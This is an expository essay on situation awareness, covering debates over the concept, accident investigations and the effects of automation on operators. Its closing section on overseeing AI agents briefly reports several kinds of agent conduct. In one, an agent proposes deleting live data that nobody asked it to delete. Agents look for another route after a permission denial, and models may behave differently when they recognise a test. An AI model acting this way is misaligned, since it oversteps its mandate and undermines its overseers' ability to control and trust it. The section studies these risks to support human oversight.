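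The American psychologist John Flach warned against treating situation awareness as a cause in the same year that Endsley published her full theory. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (Flach, 1995), he accepted the term as a description of something worth studying, but he thought that people who treated it as a cause would end up presenting awareness as the cause of itself.

Suppose a tank overflows and nobody knows what the operator was thinking. An investigator might reason as follows:

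1. The operator let the tank overflow.
2. An operator who knew that the tank was filling would have stopped it.
3. Therefore the operator did not know.
4. The tank overflowed because the operator did not know.

The overflow is the only evidence for step 3, and step 4 then uses step 3 to explain the overflow, so the investigator has learned nothing since step 1. Step 2 is also false as a general rule, because an operator may foresee an overflow and leave it to the next shift.

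In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly that their field relied on folk models, which are common-sense explanations that pass for scientific ones. Their main example was complacency about automation. They objected that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation can prove it wrong, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for.

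Explanations that combine loss of situation awareness with complacency can be circular. In Dekker's version, a pilot lost awareness because he was complacent, and the proof of his complacency is that he lost awareness. Hollnagel and Dekker later extended their criticism to the whole discipline in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024).

### Measuring awareness before the outcome

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens disputed the claims that situation awareness is a folk concept and that it can't be disproved. Researchers can compare a person's beliefs with the actual situation, and can measure this separately from the person's performance. A freeze-probe test does so before anyone knows the outcome, which avoids the circular reasoning at step 3.

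A hypothetical experiment illustrates what such a test can and can't establish. A hundred controllers each answer questions during a freeze and then resume work.

| Awareness at the freeze | Later made an error | Made no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Poor | 16 | 24 | 40 |

In the table, errors are four times as likely when awareness is poor (40% against 10%). This result isn't circular, because the two rates could have been equal, which would have counted against the theory. Some real results, such as those from sport, have counted against it. The table's correlation of about 0.35 is close to the average in real studies. The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of the concept.

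Accident investigators start from the error and have no simulation freeze in which to measure awareness, so they can't reliably infer that awareness was poor. Of the 22 controllers who made an error, 16 had poor awareness, so inferring it from the error alone would be wrong for the other six, or 27% of the time. The corresponding figure for real accidents is unknown.

Blaming an accident on lost situation awareness is circular if the only evidence for the loss is the accident itself. Investigators sometimes have other evidence. The co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 told their captain that they had lost control and had tried everything, which would have shown their confusion even if the aircraft had recovered.

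Endsley and Rodgers addressed the problem another way, by showing re-created traffic to other controllers. These controllers often missed the crucial pair of aircraft too, which suggests that the conflicts were hard to see regardless of what the original controllers were doing. However, the researchers already knew which pair mattered.

An explanation can also be true but not very useful. "He fell because he lost his balance" may be correct, but a reader still wouldn't know whether the floor was wet.

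### Hindsight and blame

Dekker also argues that it is unfair to say an operator lost situation awareness. Investigators say the operator lost awareness of a fact that they know mattered only because the accident has happened, when beforehand it was one fact among many.

Dekker imagined a doctor on trial after a patient's death, an example that Salmon, Walker and Stanton discuss in their reply to him, *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015). A lawyer asks whether accurate situation awareness is integral to good treatment, and the doctor agrees that it is. The lawyer then asks whether the doctor knew that a certain drug, combined with two others, had caused this patient problems 18 years earlier in another state. The doctor didn't know and, because of the first answer, now seems to have admitted a failure.

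Suppose the patient's records had 500 entries and each took ten seconds to read. The doctor would have needed 83 minutes to read them all, while the lawyer needs ten seconds to read the one that turned out to matter. An investigator can partly correct for this by using Pew's distinction between ideal and achievable awareness to consider what the doctor could have known in the time available. But an investigator can cite "loss of situation awareness" without making that distinction.

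Critics also cite a 2013 trial in which a Canadian court convicted the navigating officer of a sunken ferry of criminal negligence causing the deaths of two passengers. They attribute the conviction to the idea that he had a duty to maintain situation awareness. The term's importance is doubtful, because courts blamed people for not noticing things long before Endsley wrote about situation awareness. After a lorry hit a train near Kerang, Australia, in 2007, prosecutors accused the lorry driver of failing to keep a proper lookout, an expression much older than human factors research. The jury acquitted him. A scientific-sounding term may still make such an accusation more persuasive.

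Endsley rejected the charge in a 2015 exchange in *Cognition, Technology & Work*. *Situation awareness: Valid or fallacious?* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015) summarises her argument that the concept helps to diagnose faults in a system's design and does not imply that the operator is to blame. Her error taxonomy and her analysis of the *Vincennes* support this. The taxonomy begins with information that was not available, and the analysis pointed to the displays rather than the crew.

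This defends her theory well, but Dekker objects mostly to how other people use the phrase. An investigator who writes "information not available: the outflow meter was broken" gets the meter replaced, but describing the same event as "the operator lost situation awareness" could get the operator reprimanded.

### Are the three levels stages?

Diagrams of the model usually show perception, comprehension and projection in a row, followed by decision and action. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science*, a review of competing models, describe such accounts as somewhat linear, though they acknowledge that this is disputed. They argue that much skilled behaviour needs little new input. Someone driving a familiar road may steer and brake largely from expectation, which works until something on the road changes.

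Endsley answered this and other criticisms in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), attributing them to misreadings of her model. In her view, the levels rank how much a person knows, and people need not pass through them in order. Someone who understands a situation knows more than someone who has only read the instruments, but a person's understanding may come first and determine which instrument they read next.

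For example, an experienced air traffic controller hears an airliner report that it is 60 km from the airport. She hasn't yet looked at its speed, but aircraft on this route usually average 480 km/h, or 8 km a minute, so she expects it in seven and a half minutes. Another aircraft is due in seven. Half a minute is too close, so she looks up the airliner's speed and finds that it is averaging only 400 km/h. It will arrive in nine minutes, two minutes behind the other aircraft, so she doesn't need to intervene.

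The controller made her projection before she had perceived one of the facts it depended on, using a default value until she could replace it. From the projection, she knew which fact to check. With ten more calls waiting, she might have skipped the check and sent the airliner on a needless detour, or assumed a safe gap where there wasn't one.

In Tan and Zhang's study, a short lead time harmed drivers' perception more than their projection. This does not fit a model of strict stages, in which hurried people would always lose projection first.

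Endsley's answer makes her model harder to test. If the levels were a strict sequence, nobody could comprehend what they hadn't perceived, or project what they hadn't comprehended. Once default values can fill the gaps, many more results are compatible with the model. Researchers can no longer use it to predict which level will fail first when time is short, and have to find that out for each task.

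### Does good awareness have to match the situation?

Freeze-probe tests score people's answers against the true state of the simulation, as if good awareness were an accurate copy of the world. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!*, traced this idea to a view of mind and situation as two separate systems. He contrasted it with a view of the mind as a means of adapting to a situation's demands. On the second view, good awareness is the knowledge people need to act well, and an accurate copy may include much that they don't need.

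Stanton and colleagues add that experts tend to keep less detail in mind than novices, because they group details into larger patterns. The controllers Endsley and Rodgers tested fit this description, since they knew few of the aircraft's speeds but identified most of the pairs that were too close together. A test that gave equal weight to questions about speed and questions about separation would underrate them.

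Endsley's method partly addresses this by deriving the questions from people's goals and reporting the scores separately. Analysts must still decide in advance what someone needs to know, and an expert may have found a way to do the job without knowing it. In a 2015 commentary on the same debate, Wickens agreed with Endsley that several of the criticisms were fallacies and strongly endorsed the concept for practical work.

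### Distributed situation awareness

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker accept much of what Dekker says about blame, but they want to keep the concept of situation awareness and treat it as belonging to the whole system of people and equipment. In their account, called distributed situation awareness, awareness consists of the knowledge in use for a task, whether a person holds it or a device records it. Researchers study it through transactions, which are exchanges of information between parts of the system. For example, a nurse who writes an allergy on a chart makes one transaction, and the doctor who reads it makes another.

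To analyse an event, researchers draw a network of the relevant pieces of information and work out who or what had access to each at different times. They can do this from records of normal work, without freezing the task or guessing what anyone was thinking.

The Kerang collision shows how the remedies can differ. It killed 11 train passengers and injured 15 other people, including the lorry driver. He had driven the route once a week for seven years, or about 360 times, without meeting a train. He checked the warning lights but did not perceive that they were flashing.

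In Endsley's terms, this looks like a Level 1 error, with expectation as a likely cause. The obvious remedy is a warning that is harder to miss, and after the collision the crossing got boom gates, LED lights, rumble strips and active advance warning signs. Salmon and colleagues call this a component fix because it treats the driver as the faulty component.

In their own analysis, they look for information that failed to reach someone who could have used it. Nobody had passed on reports of earlier near misses at the crossing. The risk assessment tool's result did not cause enough concern, so the crossing was not due for full barriers for some time, and a tight budget lengthened the delay. Physical features at the site hid the approaching train. On this analysis, the remedies include sharing near-miss reports and changing how the authorities decide which crossings to upgrade first.

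The two approaches overlap more than the argument suggests. Salmon and colleagues count the delay in installing boom gates as a failure of the system, but dismiss their eventual installation as a component fix. Endsley's taxonomy would also include the obstructed view, as a case of information that was hard to detect. In practice, the approaches differ in how widely their remedies apply. A better way of ranking crossings could protect drivers at crossings where nobody has died yet, whereas brighter lights at Kerang protect only the drivers who use that crossing.

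Endsley objects that displays and computers hold data but are not aware of anything. She also warns that if any part of a system can hold awareness, it seems to be enough for the information to exist somewhere in that system. At Kegworth, three cabin attendants had seen signs of fire from the left engine, but the pilots relied on that engine to land. It would be odd to say that the aircraft as a whole had good awareness.

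Supporters of the distributed account would say that the transaction between cabin and cockpit never took place, while Endsley would say that the pilots did not know what the attendants had seen. Both would want the attendants to tell them. On this point the dispute is largely about what to call awareness, although the choice of word matters if it leads investigators to examine only the cockpit.

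However, attributing awareness to the system doesn't remove the circularity. Salmon and colleagues account for a system's loss of awareness by saying that awareness is an emergent property of the system and can't be reduced to any individual's thinking. This describes what they take awareness to be, but it doesn't explain why a system lost it on a particular day. At Kerang, the missing near-miss reports and the weak risk assessment explain what happened, and they would explain it equally well without any mention of awareness.

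Stanton and colleagues recommend choosing the model to suit the problem. A designer working on one pilot's display can study the pilot, while an investigator asking why a warning never arrived needs to study the system. Patrick Millot, another contributor to the 2015 exchange, also wanted to improve the concept rather than discard it, and proposed supporting teams with a shared workspace.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

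At about 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The official investigation used Endsley's model, so its report is a careful and recent example of how investigators use the phrase "loss of situation awareness".

One controller was handling both the airport's local traffic and the helicopters passing through. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes the last two minutes before the collision. When the aircraft were about 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. The crew said they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning they would keep clear of it by eye. About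 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked again whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, and the crew did not hear the words "pass behind that".

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) quotes Endsley's 1988 definition and applies it to the controller's work. A footnote describes the three levels as "sequential", the reading Endsley had rejected 11 years earlier. The same analysis says that the controller was probably relying on his expectation that the crew would stay clear, because they had said they could see the jet and visual separation had worked many times before.

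The report gives a good deal of evidence about workload. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, when he had about ten aircraft. About 90 seconds before the collision he had 12, and in the final two minutes he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, or about one every four seconds. Eight of the 12 aircraft were in the air, which makes 28 possible pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and the controller did not know, as readers of the report do, which pair would collide.

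Enough staff were on duty to give the helicopters their own controller. The local controller would then have handled seven airplanes, and a colleague five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that this might have given the helicopter crew a more timely and effective warning. But some of the airport's controllers thought that combining the positions improved awareness, because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

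The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists several causes before it mentions the control tower. The first are the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, its failure to review such routes or act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The statement then lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear. Next is the "tower team's loss of situation awareness and degraded performance", which it attributes to the high workload of the combined positions and the lack of any process for assessing risk as it arose. It then lists the Army's failure to warn pilots about errors in their altimeters.

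Here the phrase describes one step in a causal chain. Its causes are named, and so are its effects, such as inadequate traffic advisories and missing safety alerts. Some of the evidence also passes the test of existing independently of the crash. The tower's supervisor said afterwards that the positions didn't need separate controllers because there had been only one helicopter at a time, but at one point there had been five. He would have been wrong about the traffic even if every aircraft had landed safely.

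"Loss of situation awareness" is too coarse a description of the controller's failure. He noticed that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been, and he called the helicopter's crew about 20 seconds before impact. He had perceived the problem and at least partly understood it. But he did not issue a safety alert to either crew with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. That was partly a failure of response, but he still believed that the helicopter crew could see the jet, so he may not have projected a collision.

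Endsley could cite the NTSB's recommendations to support her view that the concept leads to better design. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that the tower's conflict alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was, and went off so often that controllers might have stopped responding to it. The NTSB asked for alerts that reflect severity, routes with vertical separation from approach paths, and a tool to help supervisors assess risk.

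Dekker could also cite other passages in the NTSB report. The NTSB found that the assistant controller should have been watching the aircraft in the air instead of writing down what the helicopters were doing, though it acknowledged in a footnote that such notes are a routine part of the job. It also attributed the supervisor's reduced alertness to his long time at the position and to "complacency". For the effect of time at the position, it cited an experiment in which people became slower to detect conflicting aircraft after more than 90 minutes. In the same discussion, it gave no separate evidence of complacency, which Dekker and Hollnagel had chosen as their main example of a folk model.

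Other recent investigation reports give the phrase more prominence. The ATSB (2026), Australia's transport safety bureau, found that inadequate situational awareness and a misunderstanding contributed to a near miss between a helicopter and a firefighting aircraft. The NTSB (2025) began its statement of probable cause for another near miss with the local controller's "loss of situational awareness".

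One way to judge a statement that gives "loss of situation awareness" as a cause is to delete the phrase and see what remains. In the Washington report, the high workload of the combined positions would still explain the poor advisories and missing alerts. In the 2025 near-miss report, the statement would lose its first cause, but the narrative already contains a better one. The controller expected a departing aircraft to have left sooner, and so did not scan the traffic properly. This explanation is more useful because a display or a radio call could correct a wrong expectation about a departure time, unlike a loss of awareness.

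## Why people who monitor automation lose awareness

The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 expected the autopilot to hold their altitude, and FirstEnergy's operators expected their alarm software to warn them of trouble. Neither group noticed when the automation stopped doing so. Researchers call such people "out of the loop", meaning that they monitor automation but no longer know enough to detect its failure or take over promptly.

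### The ironies of automation

The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had a lot of responsibility and very little to do. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, published the same year, explained why people in such jobs may be least prepared when they are most needed.

Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often including the response to abnormal conditions. The operator then takes over only when something has gone wrong, and needs more skill than usual after long periods without practice.

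Manual skill declines first. A practised operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This also makes comprehension harder, because the out-of-practice operator can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy control.

Mental models fade in the same way, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack the skills of the first people to monitor automated plants, who were former manual operators.

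People who monitor automation also have a less detailed model of the situation. Operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm immediately does not have that time. In the original tank example, the tank overflows after 15 minutes, so an operator who needed that long to get a feel for the process would not be ready until it overflowed.

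Bainbridge argued from laboratory studies that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit comes from monotonous tasks, though, and the work in many control rooms is more varied.

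Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps a tank at 70 m³ by adjusting its outlet valve. Liquid flows in at 5 m³ a minute, and the valve can let out 8 m³ a minute when fully open. A filter then starts to clog, and each minute the maximum outflow drops by 0.2 m³ a minute. The controller keeps opening the valve to compensate, so the level stays at 70 m³ for 15 minutes and starts to rise only once the valve is fully open. An operator working the valve by hand would have noticed having to keep opening it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for such unusual movements and make their failures obvious.

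### Three explanations

Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed three reasons why automation reduces awareness: people become less vigilant, they process information passively, and they get poorer feedback.

Operators may lose vigilance through long hours of watching or through complacency. Gouraud (2017) describes complacent operators as overestimating a system's competence and so putting less effort into monitoring it. Their minds then wander, often without their realising.

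Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simple simulator while automation monitored the engines for faults. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability varied. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the missed faults. This suggests that complacency is less a matter of laziness than of choosing where to direct limited attention. Because the study measured detection directly, it also partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel, who called complacency a folk model.

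A change in equipment can make feedback poorer. In most Boeing airliners, the thrust levers move when the automation changes engine power, so a pilot can see or feel the change. In Airbus airliners, the levers stay still, so the pilot has to read the instruments.

Passive processing means receiving a conclusion without working it out. A driver who chooses each turn learns how the roads connect. A passenger may see the same streets and be just as alert, yet be unable to find the way back because they never had to work out how the streets connect.

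### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared these explanations by having people choose routes for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using stored rules. The researchers varied how much of the decision the program made.

| Degree of automation | How the route was chosen |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person chose without help |
| Decision support | The program made recommendations and the person chose |
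| Consent | The program chose, but acted only if the person agreed |
| Veto | The program chose and acted unless the person objected |
| Full automation | The program chose and acted by itself |

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to choose routes without it. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. Their comprehension (Level 2) had also been lower while the system was working, though their perception (Level 1) had not. Awareness fell less with intermediate degrees of automation.

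Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. People who had stopped paying attention should have known fewer of the basic facts, and the displays gave everyone much the same information. This is good evidence that a person can monitor attentively without understanding what they see. It doesn't rule out the other two causes in other settings, since an operator on a night shift has far more opportunity to lose vigilance than a volunteer in a short experiment. Route choices are also fairly self-contained. Someone taking over a tank or an aircraft has to catch up with a situation that keeps changing, so the delay could do more harm.

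### How much of the job to automate

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. They had 30 people try different ways of sharing these functions with a computer.

Automating the last function, carrying out the choice, helped most while everything worked, but it slowed people's recovery when the automation failed. Endsley later reported that recovery was slowest when people had queued up tasks in advance for the computer to carry out. By the passive processing argument, these people should have recovered fairly well, because they still made every decision. They may have been slow because they were focused on upcoming tasks in the queue rather than the current one.

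People also had higher awareness and lower workload when the computer chose between the options, which fits the 1995 experiment even less well. Handing over a decision may reduce people's understanding of it but free their attention for the rest of the situation. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task.

A smaller experiment supports leaving people the final decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes how 12 professional pilots tracked a target course, monitored instruments and aimed weapons. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task this way than when the computer also fired. Both kinds of automation reduced tracking errors compared with doing everything by hand.

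Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The losses were most likely when automation moved from helping people interpret information to choosing actions for them. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

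Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) doubted that results from simplified laboratory tasks would apply to trained people doing complicated work. They tested licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of that trade-off. Trained operators may still know the plant well enough to compensate for being less involved, but it is unclear whether they could do so after years with little practice.

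### Confusion over modes

An operator may be closely involved and still misunderstand what the automation is doing. Many systems have modes, settings that change what a control does or what a number means. In a 1994 simulator study of 20 airline pilots, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that most difficulties came from poor awareness of the current mode and gaps in the pilots' mental models, especially in unusual situations with little time.

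On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg descended too fast and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The same knob set either an angle of descent or a vertical speed, depending on the autopilot's mode. The pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. If the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, entering "33" set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Investigators could not prove that this happened, and Endsley lists it only as a possible mode error.

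At a ground speed of 145 knots, or about 14,700 feet a minute, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree path descends about 850 feet a minute (14,700 × tan 3.3°). A crew 3,000 feet above the ground would expect the descent to take three and a half minutes. At 3,300 feet a minute, it would take 55 seconds. The mode error would have created severe time pressure that the crew had no reason to suspect. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, so that the two settings looked less alike.

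Working out what automation is doing can take longer than noticing that something is wrong. On 20 December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 accepted a late change of runway at Cali, Colombia, and had to reprogram their route while descending. They entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, but the computer's database gave that letter to a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali.

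According to Endsley, the crew took more than a minute to notice and then several minutes to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the correct course but kept descending, apparently without realising how close the mountains were. The aircraft crashed, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The navigation display showed the programmed route clearly but not the terrain, so it helped the crew more with the immediate goal of following a route than with the wider goal of staying clear of the ground. The automation had also given them more work at the busiest part of the flight.

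### Taking over an automated car

Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were generally faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they had been holding a device such as a phone.

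Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers resume control without urgency, when they felt ready, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally responded less well, so a fast takeover can reflect time pressure more than readiness.

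The next table compares the time to intervene with the times that different experiments found for awareness and steady driving.

| What the driver regains | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the controls | 2.7 s on average | Zhang, de Winter and colleagues |
| Level 1: where nearby cars are | Improves for up to 12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Level 1: how fast nearby cars are moving | Still improving between 12 and 20 s | Lu and colleagues |
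| Level 2: what the traffic means for the driver | No clear figure; scores changed little with more time | Tan and Zhang |
| Level 3: where a hidden hazard might appear | At least 8 s | The latent-hazard study that Lu and colleagues cite |
| Steady steering | 35 to 40 s | Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) |

At 120 km/h, a car travels 90 metres in 2.7 seconds and 400 metres in 12. A driver could therefore travel 310 metres with hands on the wheel before having a good idea of where the other cars are. The experiments used different roads, tasks and tests, so their times can't be added together. The lack of a figure for comprehension is a serious gap, because comprehension was the level that fell in the route-choice experiment.

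### Remote drivers and ship operators

A remote operator may have to take over a vehicle they weren't watching. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked ten drivers to watch eight videos of real roads and describe what was happening and what could happen next. Their answers mixed comprehension and prediction instead of moving from one to the other, which supports Endsley's view that the levels need not come in order. The participants were not under time pressure and never had to drive, so the study can't show how quickly a remote operator would be ready to take over.

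Remote drivers also get less feedback. Linkov and Vanžura point out that remote drivers can't feel the car's speed, the slope of the road or the weight of the load, and may not hear an engine problem. There can be blind spots between the cameras. A remote driver has to check a gauge for information that a driver in the car takes in without effort, and each check takes time.

Taking over from automation takes longer on a ship than in a car, although ships move more slowly. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises recent research on takeover times. First experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest that takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. In a 2025 survey about merchant ships, respondents estimated that it would take minutes to respond and regain awareness, including the walk to the controls, but their answers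 varied widely.

Companies hope that one person will eventually supervise several vessels. In a controlled study from 2024, operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and their performance also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. An example suggests why these two problems compound each other. Suppose two vessels need help at once, the operator has 60 seconds to take over both, and each takeover requires 20 seconds. If the operator spends 45 seconds on the first vessel, only 15 remain for the second, and the ratio of time required to time available is 1.33. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person could supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

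One vessel-control system is designed to give the operator more time. When something unusual happens, an AI model that interprets camera images chooses a cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths over open water, or keeps the vessel where it is. The operator can override it at any time. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones, and the system kept the boat further from fires than simpler rules did. It also worked from alert to handover in a trial on the water, but the trial used only one vessel, so it did not show whether the system helps someone supervising several.

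### When automation improves awareness

Automation can improve people's awareness if they use the time it frees to look around. In a 2014 review, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers with adaptive cruise control or highly automated cars could be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they were motivated or told to look for objects. Their awareness was worse if they did something else. Drivers in highly automated cars often did, completing about 2.6 times as many unrelated tasks on an in-car display as manual drivers.

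Some research that Linkov and Vanžura cite also found better awareness with adaptive cruise control, at least in normal driving. One proposed explanation they report for the conflicting results is that automation reduces awareness only when it takes over a task that needs conscious attention. Experienced drivers steer with little thought, so automatic steering frees little attention and only slightly reduces their involvement.

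Automation can also help with projection. Bainbridge described a study in which pilots with an autopilot planned in more depth during an aircraft emergency, but in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, perhaps because they left those conditions to the autopilot.

In the talk *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley separates automation that monitors and integrates information from automation that generates options, decides or carries out tasks. For the tank, a display that calculates net inflow and time to overflow would be the first kind, and a controller that closes the valve would be the second. This distinction is close to the boundary in Onnasch's meta-analysis, and it fits the evidence for predictor displays.

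Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change, for example by taking over more work when the operator is busy and returning it later. A review from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, found that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation, although the research was limited. But studies Endsley cites found that starting up automation when people are already busy adds to their workload.

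### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley summed up these problems as the automation conundrum. As designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware and less likely to be able to take over when they have to.

The conundrum is about what happens after automation fails, so it doesn't imply that better automation causes more accidents. The number of accidents also depends on how often the automation fails, as in these invented figures.

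| System | Failures per million hours | Successful takeovers | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Twice as reliable | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| Ten times as reliable | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Doubling the reliability makes this system more dangerous, because takeovers fail three times as often. A tenfold improvement makes it safer, even though people recover from only half of the failures. Automation may therefore pass through a dangerous middle range as designers improve it, where it is reliable enough that people stop watching but still needs them to step in.

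Endsley's claim also combines increases in reliability and autonomy, which can happen separately. A simple alarm, for example, can be extremely reliable while leaving every decision to a person. Most of the evidence in Onnasch's meta-analysis concerns how much the automation does. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) provide more direct evidence on reliability. They found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable. The nuclear simulator study gives reason to doubt that the same losses occur in every kind of work.

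A poorly informed operator's ability to take over also depends on how much time they have. A car that can stop safely by itself may give its driver several minutes to understand the situation, while one that just hands back control gives a few seconds. Bainbridge recommended automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds, and well-practised manual responses to gain time in slower ones.

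Aviation is a partly encouraging precedent. Casner (2019), in *What Do We Tell Drivers*, recounts how cockpit automation prevented many common kinds of crash but introduced new ones, and how a concerted effort to educate pilots then helped. Pilots practise failures in simulators, but few drivers do, and Casner found that drivers' training usually amounted to some extra pages in the owner's manual. If an automated car needed an urgent takeover once in 10,000 hours, someone who drove 300 hours a year would face one about every 33 years. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to take over.

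## What the three levels require of people who oversee AI systems

Someone supervising an automated car knows that the car is meant to follow the road. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with limited human direction, may do almost anything a person can do on a computer. The person who monitors it and intervenes when needed therefore has to find out what it is doing before judging whether it is doing it properly.

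AI researchers often use "situational awareness" differently, to mean an AI model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Rudolf Laine and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 13,000 questions to test whether language models know, for example, what kind of system they are and whether they are in a test or in real use. A model could answer them all correctly while its overseer did not know what it was doing. The two kinds of awareness are still connected, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which gives the overseer less reason to expect the same behaviour later.

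### A request to delete old orders

Suppose an online shop tells a coding agent, which writes and runs software, to make order searches faster. The agent finds that 1.2 million cancelled orders are slowing the searches. It asks permission to run a script called cleanup.py, which would delete those orders from the shop's database.

| Level | What the overseer needs to know | Answer |
|---|---|---|
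| 1 | Which database the script will change | The live one, not the test copy |
| 1 | What the script does | It deletes 1.2 million cancelled orders |
| 1 | When the shop last made a backup | Six hours ago |
| 2 | Whether the change fits the request | It speeds up searches, but nobody asked for a deletion |
| 2 | Who else uses the cancelled orders | The finance staff, to pay refunds |
| 3 | What will happen while the script runs | Customers can't place orders for 20 minutes |
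| 3 | What undoing it would involve | Restoring the whole backup would lose six hours of new orders |

The projections take some arithmetic. At 1,000 deletions a second, the script will take 20 minutes. If the shop receives five orders a minute, it will miss about 100 orders in that time, and restoring the backup would lose 1,800 orders. An overseer who knew all this would probably tell the agent to move the cancelled orders to an archive overnight.

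An approval request may show only the name of the script the agent wants to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the approval request was uninformative, because such requests show a command rather than its effects. This is a Level 1 failure because, as with a broken meter, the user isn't shown the information they need. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to proceed without asking.

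The example is realistic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, lists mistakes from the company's internal log, including an agent's attempt to restructure a live database.

The overseer should also project what the agent will do after a refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents look for another way to proceed when someone denies a request. An overseer who refuses the script without saying why may soon get a request to delete the same orders with a different command.

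### What differs from older automation

A pilot can learn what each autopilot mode does because the list of modes is fixed, but agents have no such list. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the three levels to agents in a conceptual paper, *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*. They point out that an agent can revise its plan as it goes. An update can also change how the "same" agent behaves. An overseer's mental model may therefore go out of date without any sign.

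Agents also leave long records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At ten seconds each, one person would need 194 hours to read them.

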